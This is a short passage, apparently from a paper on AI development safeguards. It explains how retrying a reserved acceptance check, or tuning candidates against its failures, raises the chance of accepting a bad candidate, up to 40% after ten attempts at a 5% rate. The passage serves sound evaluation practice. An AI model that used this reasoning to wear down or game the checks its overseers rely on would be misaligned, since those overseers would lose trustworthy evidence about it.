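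If the final candidate fails the reserved check and the developer restarts the search and tries the check again, the chance of eventually accepting a bad candidate grows with each attempt, to as much as 40% after ten attempts with f at 5%. If the developer also uses the failures to improve the next candidate, the check becomes part of an adaptive search, like a test set that researchers use repeatedly. To keep the check in reserve, the developer therefore has to be willing to discard a failed candidate, perhaps one that took a lot of resources to produce, without using the check to find out how to fix it.
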